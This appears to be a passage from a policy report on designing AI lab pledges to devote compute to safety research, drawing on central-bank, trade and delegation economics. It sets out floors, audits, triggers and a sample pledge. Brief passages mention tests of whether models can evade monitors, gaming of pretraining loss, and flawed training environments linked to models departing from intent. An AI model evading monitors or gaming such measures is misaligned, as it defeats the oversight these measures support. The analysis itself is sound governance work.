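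A higher floor sometimes binds. With squared losses, the best floor equals the average of the best shares in the cases where it binds. A floor that binds when the best share is 40 or 10 should be (0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 10)/0.9, or about 36.7. The lab then misses the best share by 3.3 points in ordinary times, when the best share is 40, by 26.7 when it is 10, and by the usual 10 when it is 70. The average loss is 90.

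That is only a little better than the loss of 100 under discretion. A floor of 10 also loses 90, because it produces the right result in the low case and has no effect in ordinary times. The two floors tie because 10 points is exactly the size of temptation at which the higher floor starts to do better than the lower one. The next table gives society's average loss for different sizes of temptation.

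| Floor | Temptation of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22.5 | 90 | 360 | 842.5 |
| 36.7 percent | 82.5 | 90 | 120 | 191 |
| 40 percent | 92.5 | 100 | 130 | 180 |

The best floor rises with the temptation, as it does in both papers. Once the temptation passes about 32 points, the best floor is 40, and the lab stays at 40 even when the best share is 70. Athey and colleagues would leave no discretion in this case.

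In the original example, 36.7 is the best floor but not the best rule. If outsiders knew that 10, 40 and 70 were the only possible best shares, they could let the lab choose only among those three. A lab that wanted 30 would pick 40, because 10 is further away, and society would lose nothing. Amador and colleagues find the same when needs take only two values and the temptation is small, but they note that the result doesn't hold for a continuous range. A real lab could have evidence for 33 or 27, and if the allowed choices included those numbers, the lab would be tempted to pick them in ordinary times.

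Limiting a party to coarse choices can still keep it somewhat honest. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, a central bank that must keep money growth fixed can't credibly announce its exact forecast, but it can credibly say which of two ranges the forecast falls in. The bank would like to exaggerate slightly, but naming the wrong range would exaggerate more than it wants.

All these models also rule out payments. If the lab had to pay 20, in the example's units, for each point below 40 and received 20 for each point above, it would choose the best share every time, without a floor or an audit. Athey and colleagues mention work by the economist Carl Walsh showing that pay can solve the problem for a central banker who cares about it, but they add that such contracts are at best rare. For a lab, someone would have to fund the payments. The price per point must also be twice the temptation, which outsiders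 don't know.

### Paying to check a claim

The floor's main drawback is that it blocks a large cut in the rare case when one is right. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an auditor for such cases. In their model, someone delegates a decision to a better-informed agent, as when a company's headquarters lets a division manager set spending. The manager wants to spend more than headquarters would. An audit reveals what the division needs, but it costs money. If it is cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to the limit, or ask for an audit and receive the amount it supports.

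Many institutions already work this way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how World Trade Organization members can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must show that special circumstances exist before exceeding it. Germany's fiscal rule has an escape clause for natural disasters and unusual emergencies. Halac and Yared note that parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for paying back the excess.

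In a safety pledge, the lab would have to submit to an audit whenever it asked to go below the floor. With a floor of 40 percent, the lab stays at the floor in ordinary times and society loses nothing. One time in ten, the best share is 70, the lab chooses 60, and society loses 100. The best share is 10 equally often. The lab then asks for an audit, the auditors confirm its evidence, and it goes down to 10, so society loses only the cost of the audit, c. The average loss is 10 + 0.1c, which is below 90 as long as an audit costs less than 800.

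That is a lot to be able to spend on an audit that prevents a mistake costing 900. It is possible because the audit happens only one time in ten, while the audit requirement keeps the lab at 40 in ordinary times. Halac and Yared make the same point about their manager. Auditing large requests also disciplines managers who don't make them, because they can no longer pretend to have a large need, so it is never best to audit everyone, however cheap audits are.

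Small cuts aren't worth an audit either. If an audit costs 100, it is worthwhile only when the best share is more than 10 points below the floor. A lab with good evidence for 35 percent should stay at 40, and the pledge should exclude cuts that small from review.

The calculation assumes that a lab with no case doesn't ask. In Halac and Yared's model an audit never makes a mistake, so leaving the agent with what it would have had without asking is enough to deter a false claim. But then the lab loses nothing by trying. If it asks in ordinary times too, audits happen nine times out of ten, and the average loss rises to 10 + 0.9c. An audit is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about 89, instead of 800.

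False claims are harder to deter if auditors can be wrong. Suppose auditors approve one false claim in five. In ordinary times, a lab that asks for 30 percent then has a one-in-five chance of avoiding a loss of 100, which gives it an expected gain of 20 before any penalty. Because the lab is refused four times out of five, the penalty for a refusal must exceed 25 to deter it.

An honest lab would still request approval under a much larger penalty. When the best share is 10, approval lowers its loss from 1,600 to 100. Even if auditors wrongly refuse one honest request in five, the lab will still ask unless the penalty for a refusal exceeds 6,000. The penalty for a refused request can therefore be between 25 and 6,000, whereas a penalty for every cut below a pledge of exactly 40 percent had to be between 100 and 400. The pledge could set the penalty as paying for the failed audit, having the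 refusal published, and being barred from asking again for a year.

When audits are expensive, Halac and Yared find that it can be better to audit only moderate requests and allow drastic ones without an audit. As with the menu of 10, 40 and 70, a moderately tempted lab won't take the only unaudited cut if it is far deeper than the lab wants. This works only if the people enforcing the rule let some parties take a deeper cut than anyone thinks right. Halac and Yared show that when the rule-maker can't commit to allowing such cuts, the limit with an audited escape is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. A company board or a government would probably find it hard to stand by while a lab made a cut that everyone knew was too deep, so the simpler rule suits safety pledges better.

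### What outsiders can learn from the record alone

If a lab refuses audits and nobody can enforce a floor, outsiders have only the lab's record, which shows how often it has cut its share but not why.

Canzoneri's answer for central banks builds on the theory of cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982). Cartel members agree to hold back production, but each sees only the market price. A low price may mean that someone is secretly overproducing, or just that customers are buying less. They also agree to compete at full strength for a while whenever the price drops below a certain level, whatever the cause.

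Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explains how this works in Canzoneri's model. As in Barro and Gordon's model, the punishment is one period of high expected inflation. But the public can't see whether the bank cheated, so it punishes the bank whenever inflation exceeds a threshold. With the right threshold, the bank never cheats. Its forecasts are still sometimes badly wrong, so inflation occasionally exceeds the threshold and the public punishes a bank that everyone knows is honest.

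Rogoff doesn't find this behavior very plausible, but the punishment is necessary because the bank could cheat safely if the public forgave it whenever it was probably honest.

The same applies to a lab. Suppose an honest lab needs to cut its safety share in one quarter out of ten, and an opportunistic lab makes cuts in five out of ten. Outsiders watch the lab for two years and punish it if it cuts too often.

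| Cuts in eight quarters that lead to punishment | Chance of punishing the honest lab | Chance of punishing the opportunistic lab |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 19 percent | 96 percent |
| Three or more | 4 percent | 86 percent |
| Four or more | 0.5 percent | 64 percent |

Any threshold risks punishing an honest lab, because even a lab that never lies could have eight bad quarters in a row. If outsiders punished only records that an honest lab could never produce, they would never punish anyone.

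Because honest labs will sometimes be punished, punishment shouldn't last longer than deterrence requires. Suppose that in any quarter an honest lab has a 5 percent chance of triggering punishment and a cheating lab has a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that a lab loses as much from a quarter of punishment as it gains from a quarter of cheating, and that it doesn't discount the future. Cheating adds 25 percentage points to the risk, so the loss from punishment has to be four times the gain from cheating. That takes five quarters instead of four, because a lab already under punishment can't trigger a new one in the meantime, which offsets part of its loss. An honest lab would then spend a fifth of its time under punishment. If punishment were permanent, an honest lab would come under it after five years on average.

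A short punishment isn't necessarily best, however. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce on later work with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti. They found that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is usually less efficient, because the wider range makes it harder to tell good behavior from bad. Suppose outsiders react only to more extreme records, which an honest lab produces 1 percent of the time and a cheating lab 15 percent. The punishment now has to last eight quarters, but an honest lab spends only about 7 percent of its time being punished. The best punishment may be fairly long and rare, but it should still have an end date.

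Rogoff's larger complaint is that many combinations of threshold and punishment are self-sustaining, and the theory gives the public no way to know which one to expect. A written pledge can help by specifying how many cuts are too many and what happens next. For example, a fourth cut in two years could suspend the lab's right to use the exception for the next two years. That punishment would also hurt the public, since the lab would have to stay at 40 percent even if the best share fell to 10.

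### Where the models fit badly

Eight quarters is a long time in AI development, and a lab may face few such choices. Oh and Garfinkel point out that in their model, reputation doesn't restrain the bank at all if everyone knows which period is the last. The bank will cheat in that period, so it has no reputation to protect in the period before and cheats then too, and so on back to the first period. This doesn't happen if the end date is uncertain and the lab cares enough about the future.

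The table of cuts also treats each quarter as independent of the others, as Athey and colleagues do. Halac and Yared drop this assumption in a separate paper on government budgets, because economic shocks tend to last. Evidence about safety probably lasts too. If a new method makes safety work much easier this spring, it will still be easier in the autumn, and an honest lab may have good reason to keep its share low all year. Its record would then look like the opportunistic lab's. Outsiders would do better to count separate decisions to cut, but there will be even fewer of those.

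Nobody outside the lab knows how strong its temptation is, and the lab may not know either until a rival gets close. Amador and colleagues allow for uncertain temptation, and the best rule still includes a floor, set according to how likely each level of temptation is. In the worked example, it is safer to set the floor too high than too low. If the temptation is equally likely to be 5 or 20 points, a floor of 36.7 loses about 101 on average and a floor of 10 loses about 191. The lower floor is better when the temptation is mild but does much more harm when it is strong.

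The models mostly assume that the evidence is private, but a lab has some control over how private it is. Rogoff discusses work by Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer in which a central bank chooses to control the money supply imprecisely so that the public can't read its intentions. A lab could similarly keep poor records of what its safety teams achieve, or skip a test whose result outsiders could understand. If a pledge grants extra discretion because the evidence is hard to check, the lab has a reason to keep the evidence hard to check.

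Finally, Halac and Yared's auditor finds the truth, whereas two careful reviewers could read the same test results and disagree, one concluding that the best share is 10 percent and the other 25 percent. The pledge can still set a new floor from such a range. If every value between 10 and 25 is equally likely, the best floor is the midpoint, 17.5 percent, and the average loss is only about 19. But the lab supplies most of the evidence, so it can try to widen the range. For each point that it persuades the reviewers to lower the bottom of the range, the new floor falls by half a point, even if the lab never proves that any particular share is right.

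## Writing the grounds for revision into the promise

A lab can most easily defend different readings of a pledge when the pledge leaves its terms undefined. If a pledge to devote compute to safety research doesn't define safety research, the lab may be able to meet it without reallocating any compute. The best time to define such terms is at signing, when nobody yet knows which definition will suit the lab.

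### A share of what?

Dean and Larsen illustrate how a developer might report its use of compute. In their example, capability research takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, other research (which includes safety) 4 percent, and classifiers that screen for misuse another 4 percent. Most of the rest is idle. After a large shift away from capabilities, their example developer uses 19 percent for capability research, 51 percent for customers, and 11 percent each for other research and classifiers. Even if all the other research is safety work, the safety share depends heavily on how the pledge defines it.

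| How the pledge defines the safety share | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Safety research as a share of all research | 6 percent | 37 percent |
| Safety research and classifiers, as a share of research and classifiers | 11 percent | 54 percent |

After the shift, a developer that had promised 40 percent could be far short, slightly short or well over.

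Measuring safety research as a share of all compute leaves the least room for relabeling, but a lab that bought chips to serve new customers would also have to do more safety research, and it could blame those customers for any shortfall. Research compute is a better base because the pledge is about the choice between capability and safety research. However, a lab could still raise its safety share by relabeling research as product work. If it relabeled 30 of its original 64 points of capability research as product development, and the pledge didn't count that as research, the safety share would rise from 6 to about 10.5 percent. The pledge should therefore count all training and experiments as research, whichever team runs them, and count classifiers as part of serving customers.

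The percentage also needs a base that grows with the lab. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's main scenario, a fifth of today's compute is only 5 percent of what the lab will have in a year. A share of current research compute avoids this, but a lab could meet it by cutting capability research without adding any safety compute. Requiring a minimum amount of safety compute as well as the percentage prevents that. The lab should also report an average over each quarter, since it could otherwise pick a week when the share was high.

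Headcount is an easy unit to measure, but it means little once agents do most of the work. Dean and Larsen would have companies log GPU-hours and weight them by type of chip. Without the weights, a lab could give its oldest chips to the safety teams and count the hours at full value. A lab could also give safety agents last year's model while capability teams use the newest one, so the pledge should promise safety teams equal access to models.

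Safety research is the hardest term to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work a limit on capabilities work should cover. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. For a promise to devote a share of research to safety, the same caution means counting doubtful projects toward total research but not toward safety.

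A strict definition of safety work could exclude useful research. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress, citing the training of models on human feedback and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A strict definition might have excluded both. A pledge could allow mixed projects to fill a limited part of the safety share, perhaps a quarter, so that such work can continue without displacing the rest.

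### When the obligation starts

A calendar date is the hardest starting point to manipulate. Dean and Larsen use one in their proposal for a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. The drawback of a fixed date is that capabilities may arrive well before or after it.

A trigger tied to capability avoids this but needs a definition. The example pledge in this report takes effect "once AI systems do most of its research". Anthropic has already passed that point if one counts lines of code, and so has OpenAI if one counts days of work. But people still choose most of the problems, and either company could argue that choosing problems is the larger part of research. A lab that wanted to delay the obligation could therefore do so for years without admitting that it had changed its mind.

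One sensible arrangement is to start the obligation on a fixed date or when the lab crosses a measured threshold, whichever comes first. The lab then can't postpone the obligation forever by disputing a measurement.

The share can also rise in steps. A single jump from 6 to 40 percent makes the lab's whole sacrifice depend on one disputed reading, and outsiders learn nothing about its good faith until then. If there are steps at 15 and 25 percent, a lab that means to break the pledge has to start raising the share or reveal its intention earlier. Gan's case for doing more safety work early also supports using steps.

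### Pretraining loss as a trigger

Developers train large models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. In reinforcement learning, the model then practices tasks such as coding, and the developer rewards good results.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The proposal gives a successor to monitoring written reasoning as an example of the progress required (passage reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,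 but*). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

This was a proposal for limiting training, but the same number could trigger a reallocation pledge. It has some appeal because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but names three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on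 Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan's second objection, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that a company could game the number at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but it might be unclear whether a new training objective or an odd way of splitting text into tokens was a trick.

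The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this in his own post, from which Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs. For example, Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit sooner, though OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. Davidmanheim also thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss if a reasonable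 third party decides disputes.

I think Kaplan's objections are a better reason to add other triggers to a reallocation pledge than to drop the loss trigger. He describes loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, so a very low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, while a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. The pledge can therefore make a low loss enough to start the obligation without requiring it.

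Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most closely tied to the lab's reason for waiting, since the lab postponed its safety work until AI labor could do it. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, so Kaplan's suggestion that auditors work inside the labs matters most for this measure.

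Training compute was once the obvious trigger, but it has become a poor one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pretraining used to take 90 to 99 percent of training compute, but developers now gain much from methods that the usual rules often leave out. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A pledge that copied that threshold would not apply to those models.

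### A capability index as a trigger

ptd proposes a 25 percent safety share by 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Both numbers come from an analogy with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25 is the midpoint. The worst nuclear disaster did about $700 billion of damage, while ptd estimates that the most damaging AI attack so far did $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles every 5 points, AI would match the nuclear figure after about seven doublings, or roughly 36 points, which would raise the index from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to 205. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and concedes that the share is low for that level, because one forecast places AI that outperforms top experts at 210.

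An index measures finished models, so it captures gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If a pledge had set its threshold at 155, Google could have said that the model hadn't reached it, while critics could have pointed to the upper end of the range. The pledge must therefore specify which figure counts, and the upper end is the safer choice.

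Steps reduce the damage from such errors. If the safety share rises evenly from 6 percent at 169 points to 25 percent at 205, an error of 4 points changes the share by about 2 percentage points. With one jump at 205, the same error could change it by 19 percentage points.

The pledge should also specify which version of the index it uses, since Epoch may change the benchmarks or the scale. It should apply the test to every model the lab has trained, because a lab could otherwise keep its strongest model for internal research and run most of its work on it without the model ever appearing in the index.

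### Which news deserves a revision

The grounds for revising an obligation are harder to settle than when it begins, because some news may matter much less than it appears to. Gan provides the most direct estimate of how much it matters. In the model, a regulator has to fix constant shares of compute before learning how safety research works. Gan tries 13 assumed safety technologies, which differ, for example, in whether knowledge loses value as models become stronger. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best constant shares for someone who knew the technology from the start. Gan chooses the constant shares whose largest regret across the 13 technologies is smallest.

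In ten of the 13 cases, the fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice. Where safety work also advances capability, the rule falls short by 7.2 to 10.7 points across variants of the model's parameters.

If this is roughly right, a lab's announcement that safety work has proved easier or harder than expected is usually a weak reason to change the share, because either the best share has barely moved or missing it does little harm. News about spillovers deserves more attention because, in Gan's model, it changes what each allocation costs and therefore which ones the regulator can afford.

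Spillovers don't necessarily justify cutting the safety share. If safety work speeds up capabilities, better models reach customers sooner, and the same budget might pay for more safety compute. The regulator might also want to take compute from capability research to keep the overall pace unchanged. A pledge can therefore treat evidence of spillovers as grounds for replacing projects or slowing capability research, while keeping the safety share the same.

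These numbers warrant caution. Both the fixed rule and the informed alternative use constant shares, so the comparison leaves out the value of changing course halfway. The regulator in Gan's model also aims only to reduce catastrophe risk within set limits on delay and lost services, and the lab has no private aims. The model therefore estimates what society loses by ignoring new information, but doesn't account for a lab that invents it. If the lab were tempted to do so, the case for a firm rule would be even stronger.

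The hazards are assumptions too. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25 percent. In both cases, the regulator's service budget is 11.5 percent of what customers would receive during the period of rapid progress. Using that budget for early safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 points in the first case, to 51 percent, and by 11 points in the second, to 14 percent. A society that could choose its budget might well choose a smaller one in the safer world. Evidence that risk is lower than thought therefore remains a serious ground for revision, even though it can make little difference in Gan's test of fixed rules.

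### What each ground has to show

A clause that allows changes "if circumstances change materially" is close to useless in AI, because circumstances change materially every quarter. An honest lab and an opportunistic one could both invoke it at almost any time, so its use doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

Limits that depend on assessed risk have a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds them attractive in principle because they would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient algorithm. But risk assessment is subjective, which makes them less robust to bad or incompetent government. A lab that assesses its own risk under its own pledge has at least as much room for abuse.

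The six reasons from the start of this report need different evidence, and some of them don't support a cut at all.

| Ground | Evidence to require | Change it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is lower than thought | Results of tests that the pledge names, on the strongest internal model, including every rerun | A cut that ends if a newer model fails the tests |
| Safety work is easier than thought | An outside replication at production scale | A cut only where little danger remains |
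| Extra safety labor has stopped helping | A trial in which some projects lose compute and do just as well | A cut no larger than the trial supports |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities | Measured capability gains from particular projects | Different safety projects, with the same share |
| Rivals have not followed | Outside confirmation of what rivals do | Disputed |
| Money is short | None, since the share already shrinks with the budget | None |

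The requirement to report every rerun is meant to counter motivated reasoning. If the lab can repeat a test until it gets the result it wants, naming the test is little better than leaving it vague. Production scale matters because Anthropic's automated supervision experiment succeeded in the laboratory but didn't transfer cleanly to production.

I think a trial is the best way to test whether extra labor still helps. The lab could choose half of its safety projects at random and cut their compute by a quarter for three months, then ask reviewers who don't know which projects lost compute to grade the results. If both groups of projects get the same grades, the lab has decent evidence that some of the compute was idle. Three months is too short to judge slow projects, and the affected teams might work harder during the trial, so the result should allow only a temporary cut.

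### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

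The reasoning is that once a rival's release has raised the danger for everyone, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less of it. This clause is better than a bare right to respond to competition. The duty to stay more protective than the rival also limits the spiral in which two labs each cite the other to justify weaker safeguards. If one lab's safeguards rate 40 on some scale and its rival's rate 20, the stronger lab may drop to 21, but the same clause doesn't let the rival cite that drop as a reason to go below 20.

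That protection depends on labs agreeing how to compare safeguards. If each lab thinks its own are better, both can weaken them. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the safeguards are comparable and the overall risk has risen, and the clause sets no notice period or end date. A lab could follow the clause in good faith and never return to its original standard.

I wouldn't assume the clause is still in force. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki says he wants commitments like the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors or governments could enforce. If those bars bound every developer, there would be much less reason for the exception. But the essay doesn't mention the clause, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept it.

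The argument is also weaker for safety research than for safeguards. A filter on OpenAI's model doesn't protect people from a rival's model, but a research result can help protect them from both, so a reckless rival could make safety research more valuable. Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI, and warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness. Anthropic has also tied commitments to what competitors do. If a pledge allows any exception based on rivals' behavior, it should probably let the lab take compute from customers instead of from safety research.

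### Notice, expiry and replacement

International trade has a tested model for the rest of the clause. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep their tariffs below agreed levels. Under the Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, a government may depart from that promise when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry.

The government has to investigate first, hear the affected parties, and publish its findings and reasons. It may not blame imports for damage that something else caused. The protection can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must gradually loosen it if it lasts more than a year. After it ends, the government must wait at least as long as the protection lasted, and no less than two years, before protecting the same product again.

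The government should also offer its trading partners compensation. If the two sides can't agree, the partners may withdraw benefits of similar value. They have to wait three years to do so, but only if the exception was justified, meaning that imports really did rise in absolute terms and the protection follows the rules. This works because someone other than the government can rule on the case. A safety pledge lacks this kind of waiver when only the developer sees the evidence.

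The United States tested the system in March 2002, when President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of steel. American steelmakers were in real trouble, and a federal commission had found after an investigation that imports were injuring them. The European Union and seven other WTO members brought a case anyway, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States. Among other faults, it found that the commission had counted imports from all countries when it looked for injury, while the tariffs exempted Canada, Mexico and some others. Critics would have struggled to prove that mismatch if the commission had kept its reasoning private.

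The European Union was by then ready to impose tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush ended the steel tariffs in December, saying that they had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed, but the EU's threat probably explains the timing better than his stated reasons do.

The clause worked, but the tariffs lasted about 20 months, and because WTO remedies apply only to the future, the United States paid nothing for that period. In Gan's scenario, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months. A lab that could cut back a safety commitment before review might finish the race before anyone ruled against it, so the review has to come first.

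Waiting would set an honest lab back very little. Suppose it has good evidence for cutting safety research from 40 to 30 percent of its compute and must give 60 days' notice. Even if all the released compute went to capability research, Gan's square-root rule implies that this research would run only about 8 percent faster, so the lab would lose four or five days of progress by waiting. It's also hard to think of an emergency that requires an immediate cut in safety research. An increase should need no notice.

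Both the pledge and each approved cut to it should have an end date. A cut should lapse after a fixed time, such as six months, so that the lab has to make its case again. The pledge needs a date because a promise that lasts "until the risk is adequately addressed" lets the lab end it by declaring success. Reputation restrains a lab less when everyone knows the last day, so outsiders should decide whether the pledge ends or continues.

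Finally, a pledge can specify what replaces a dropped obligation. If chips freed from safety work may go to capability research, the lab has an incentive to argue for cuts. The pledge can instead send those chips to customers or to outside safety researchers. The lab may still profit, but it doesn't gain ground on its rivals by finding that safety work was unnecessary.

### A sample pledge

The numbers below are illustrative, and a real pledge would need definitions attached.

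1. **Share.** We will spend at least 15 percent of our research compute on safety research from the day of signing, 25 percent from the first threshold, and 40 percent from the second. We will average the share over each quarter and weight chips by performance. Doubtful projects count as capability research, except that mixed projects may fill up to a quarter of the safety share. Safety compute will never fall below its amount in the first quarter.
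2. **Thresholds.** We pass the first threshold on 1 January 2028 and the second on 1 January 2029. We pass either one earlier if any model we have trained, released or not, reaches the attached capability score, pretraining loss or research speed-up. Any one of them is enough, and we will use the upper end of each range of error.
3. **Listed grounds.** We may request a cut if the attached tests show that risk is lower than we assumed, if outsiders replicate a method that leaves little danger, or if a randomized trial shows that extra safety compute has stopped helping.
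4. **Excluded grounds.** Rivals' behavior, lost revenue and spillovers into capability research do not justify a cut. If spillovers are large, we will change the projects and keep the share.
5. **Review.** We will publish the request and our reasons at least 60 days before any change. Outside reviewers must approve it, and we will keep the full share until they do. If they disagree about the right share, the new minimum will be the midpoint of their range. We will not request cuts of less than 10 points.
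6. **Expiry and replacement.** An approved cut lasts six months, after which the full share returns. The released compute may go to customers or outside safety researchers, but not to capability research.
7. **Unlisted grounds.** For any other reason, we must give 120 days' notice and every reviewer must agree. The share may not fall below 25 percent, and the cut lasts three months.
8. **Failed requests and breaches.** If reviewers refuse a request, we will pay for the review, publish the refusal and make no new request for a year. If we miss the share without approval, we will give outside safety researchers twice the missing compute.
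9. **Changes to this text.** We may weaken these terms only through clause 7. The pledge ends on 31 December 2031 unless the reviewers renew it.

Without clause 9, the other clauses would have little force, because a lab could rewrite its criteria whenever it liked instead of meeting them. Developers are most likely to refuse the part of clause 4 that excludes rivals' actions as a ground for revision. A weaker version could allow a request on that ground through clause 7, with outside confirmation of what the rival has done.

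### Evidence that nobody foresaw

A list of grounds for revision can cover only what its drafters foresaw. In 2023, few people would have written a clause about reasoning models. A careful drafter might have relied on pretraining loss to track capability, but reinforcement learning soon made it an unreliable measure. If another unforeseen development makes most safety compute useless, a lab that follows the list will have no grounds to revise its promise and will waste that compute.

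But the list can cover events that the drafter didn't foresee. Trade rules require a surge of imports to result from *unforeseen* developments, without naming them, and specify the injury that the government has to show. The sample pledge is similar. Any discovery that lowers measured risk is a listed ground, so the drafter doesn't have to guess what will be discovered. The pledge also allows for surprises that call for more safety work, since it is for *at least* 40 percent.

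Some evidence will still fit none of the grounds written into the pledge, such as a finding that the pledge's tests measure the wrong thing. Clause 7 provides a slower route for these cases. In the worked example, society loses 900 in a year if the lab stays at 40 percent when the best share is 10. If the lab waits four months and then moves to a reduced share of 25 percent, renewed without a gap, society loses 300 during the wait and 150 over the rest of the year, which is half as much. A lab without a case gets nothing from this route unless it can persuade every reviewer.

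Four months is still a long time when the decisive period may last only 18 months. But if the unlisted route were faster or easier than the listed one, labs would describe every excuse as unforeseen. Once the reviewers approve a new ground, they can reduce the delay for later cases by adding it to the list, along with the evidence labs must provide to use it.

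## What the developer has to disclose

The sample pledge requires a lab to publish any request for a cut, along with its reasons, but doesn't require it to report how much safety research it is actually doing. The lab could cut that research from 40 to 15 percent without asking anyone, and outsiders might never find out.

A developer can keep quiet about a change to its pledge, what it delivered, or its evidence for the change. Suppose the lab announces a cut in its pledge to 15 percent and publishes its evidence, but has never reported the share it actually delivered. Outsiders know the new pledge but can't tell whether the lab kept the old one. If it had been delivering 12 percent all along, it would have to raise its share to meet the lower pledge.

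Now suppose the lab reports its share every quarter but announces nothing. Outsiders can see the share fall from 40 to 15 percent, so they know the lab has departed from its pledge. They can't tell whether it plans to return to 40 percent next quarter or has dropped the pledge permanently.

If the developer discloses everything except its evidence for the revision, outsiders know what changed and by how much, but they can't tell an honest lab from an opportunistic one. Canzoneri describes the same problem with central banks, whose private forecasts the public can't see.

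Announcing a change takes almost no effort, while reporting a share requires an accounting system and publishing evidence may reveal secrets. A lab therefore has less excuse for failing to announce a changed pledge than for failing to report a share or publish evidence.

### When the wording changes

AI companies have already revised safety promises without explaining why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which twelve companies describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. It scores each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider".

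The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke any promises. But a framework that combined the best provision from each company would score 54 percent, so most of them could promise much more than they do.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the framework provided only that xAI *may* give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates", so the company can choose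 the period.

Two frameworks are too few to show how common this is. The comparison also covers only documents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. They object that outsiders can't tell this from a retreat when the company gives no reasons.

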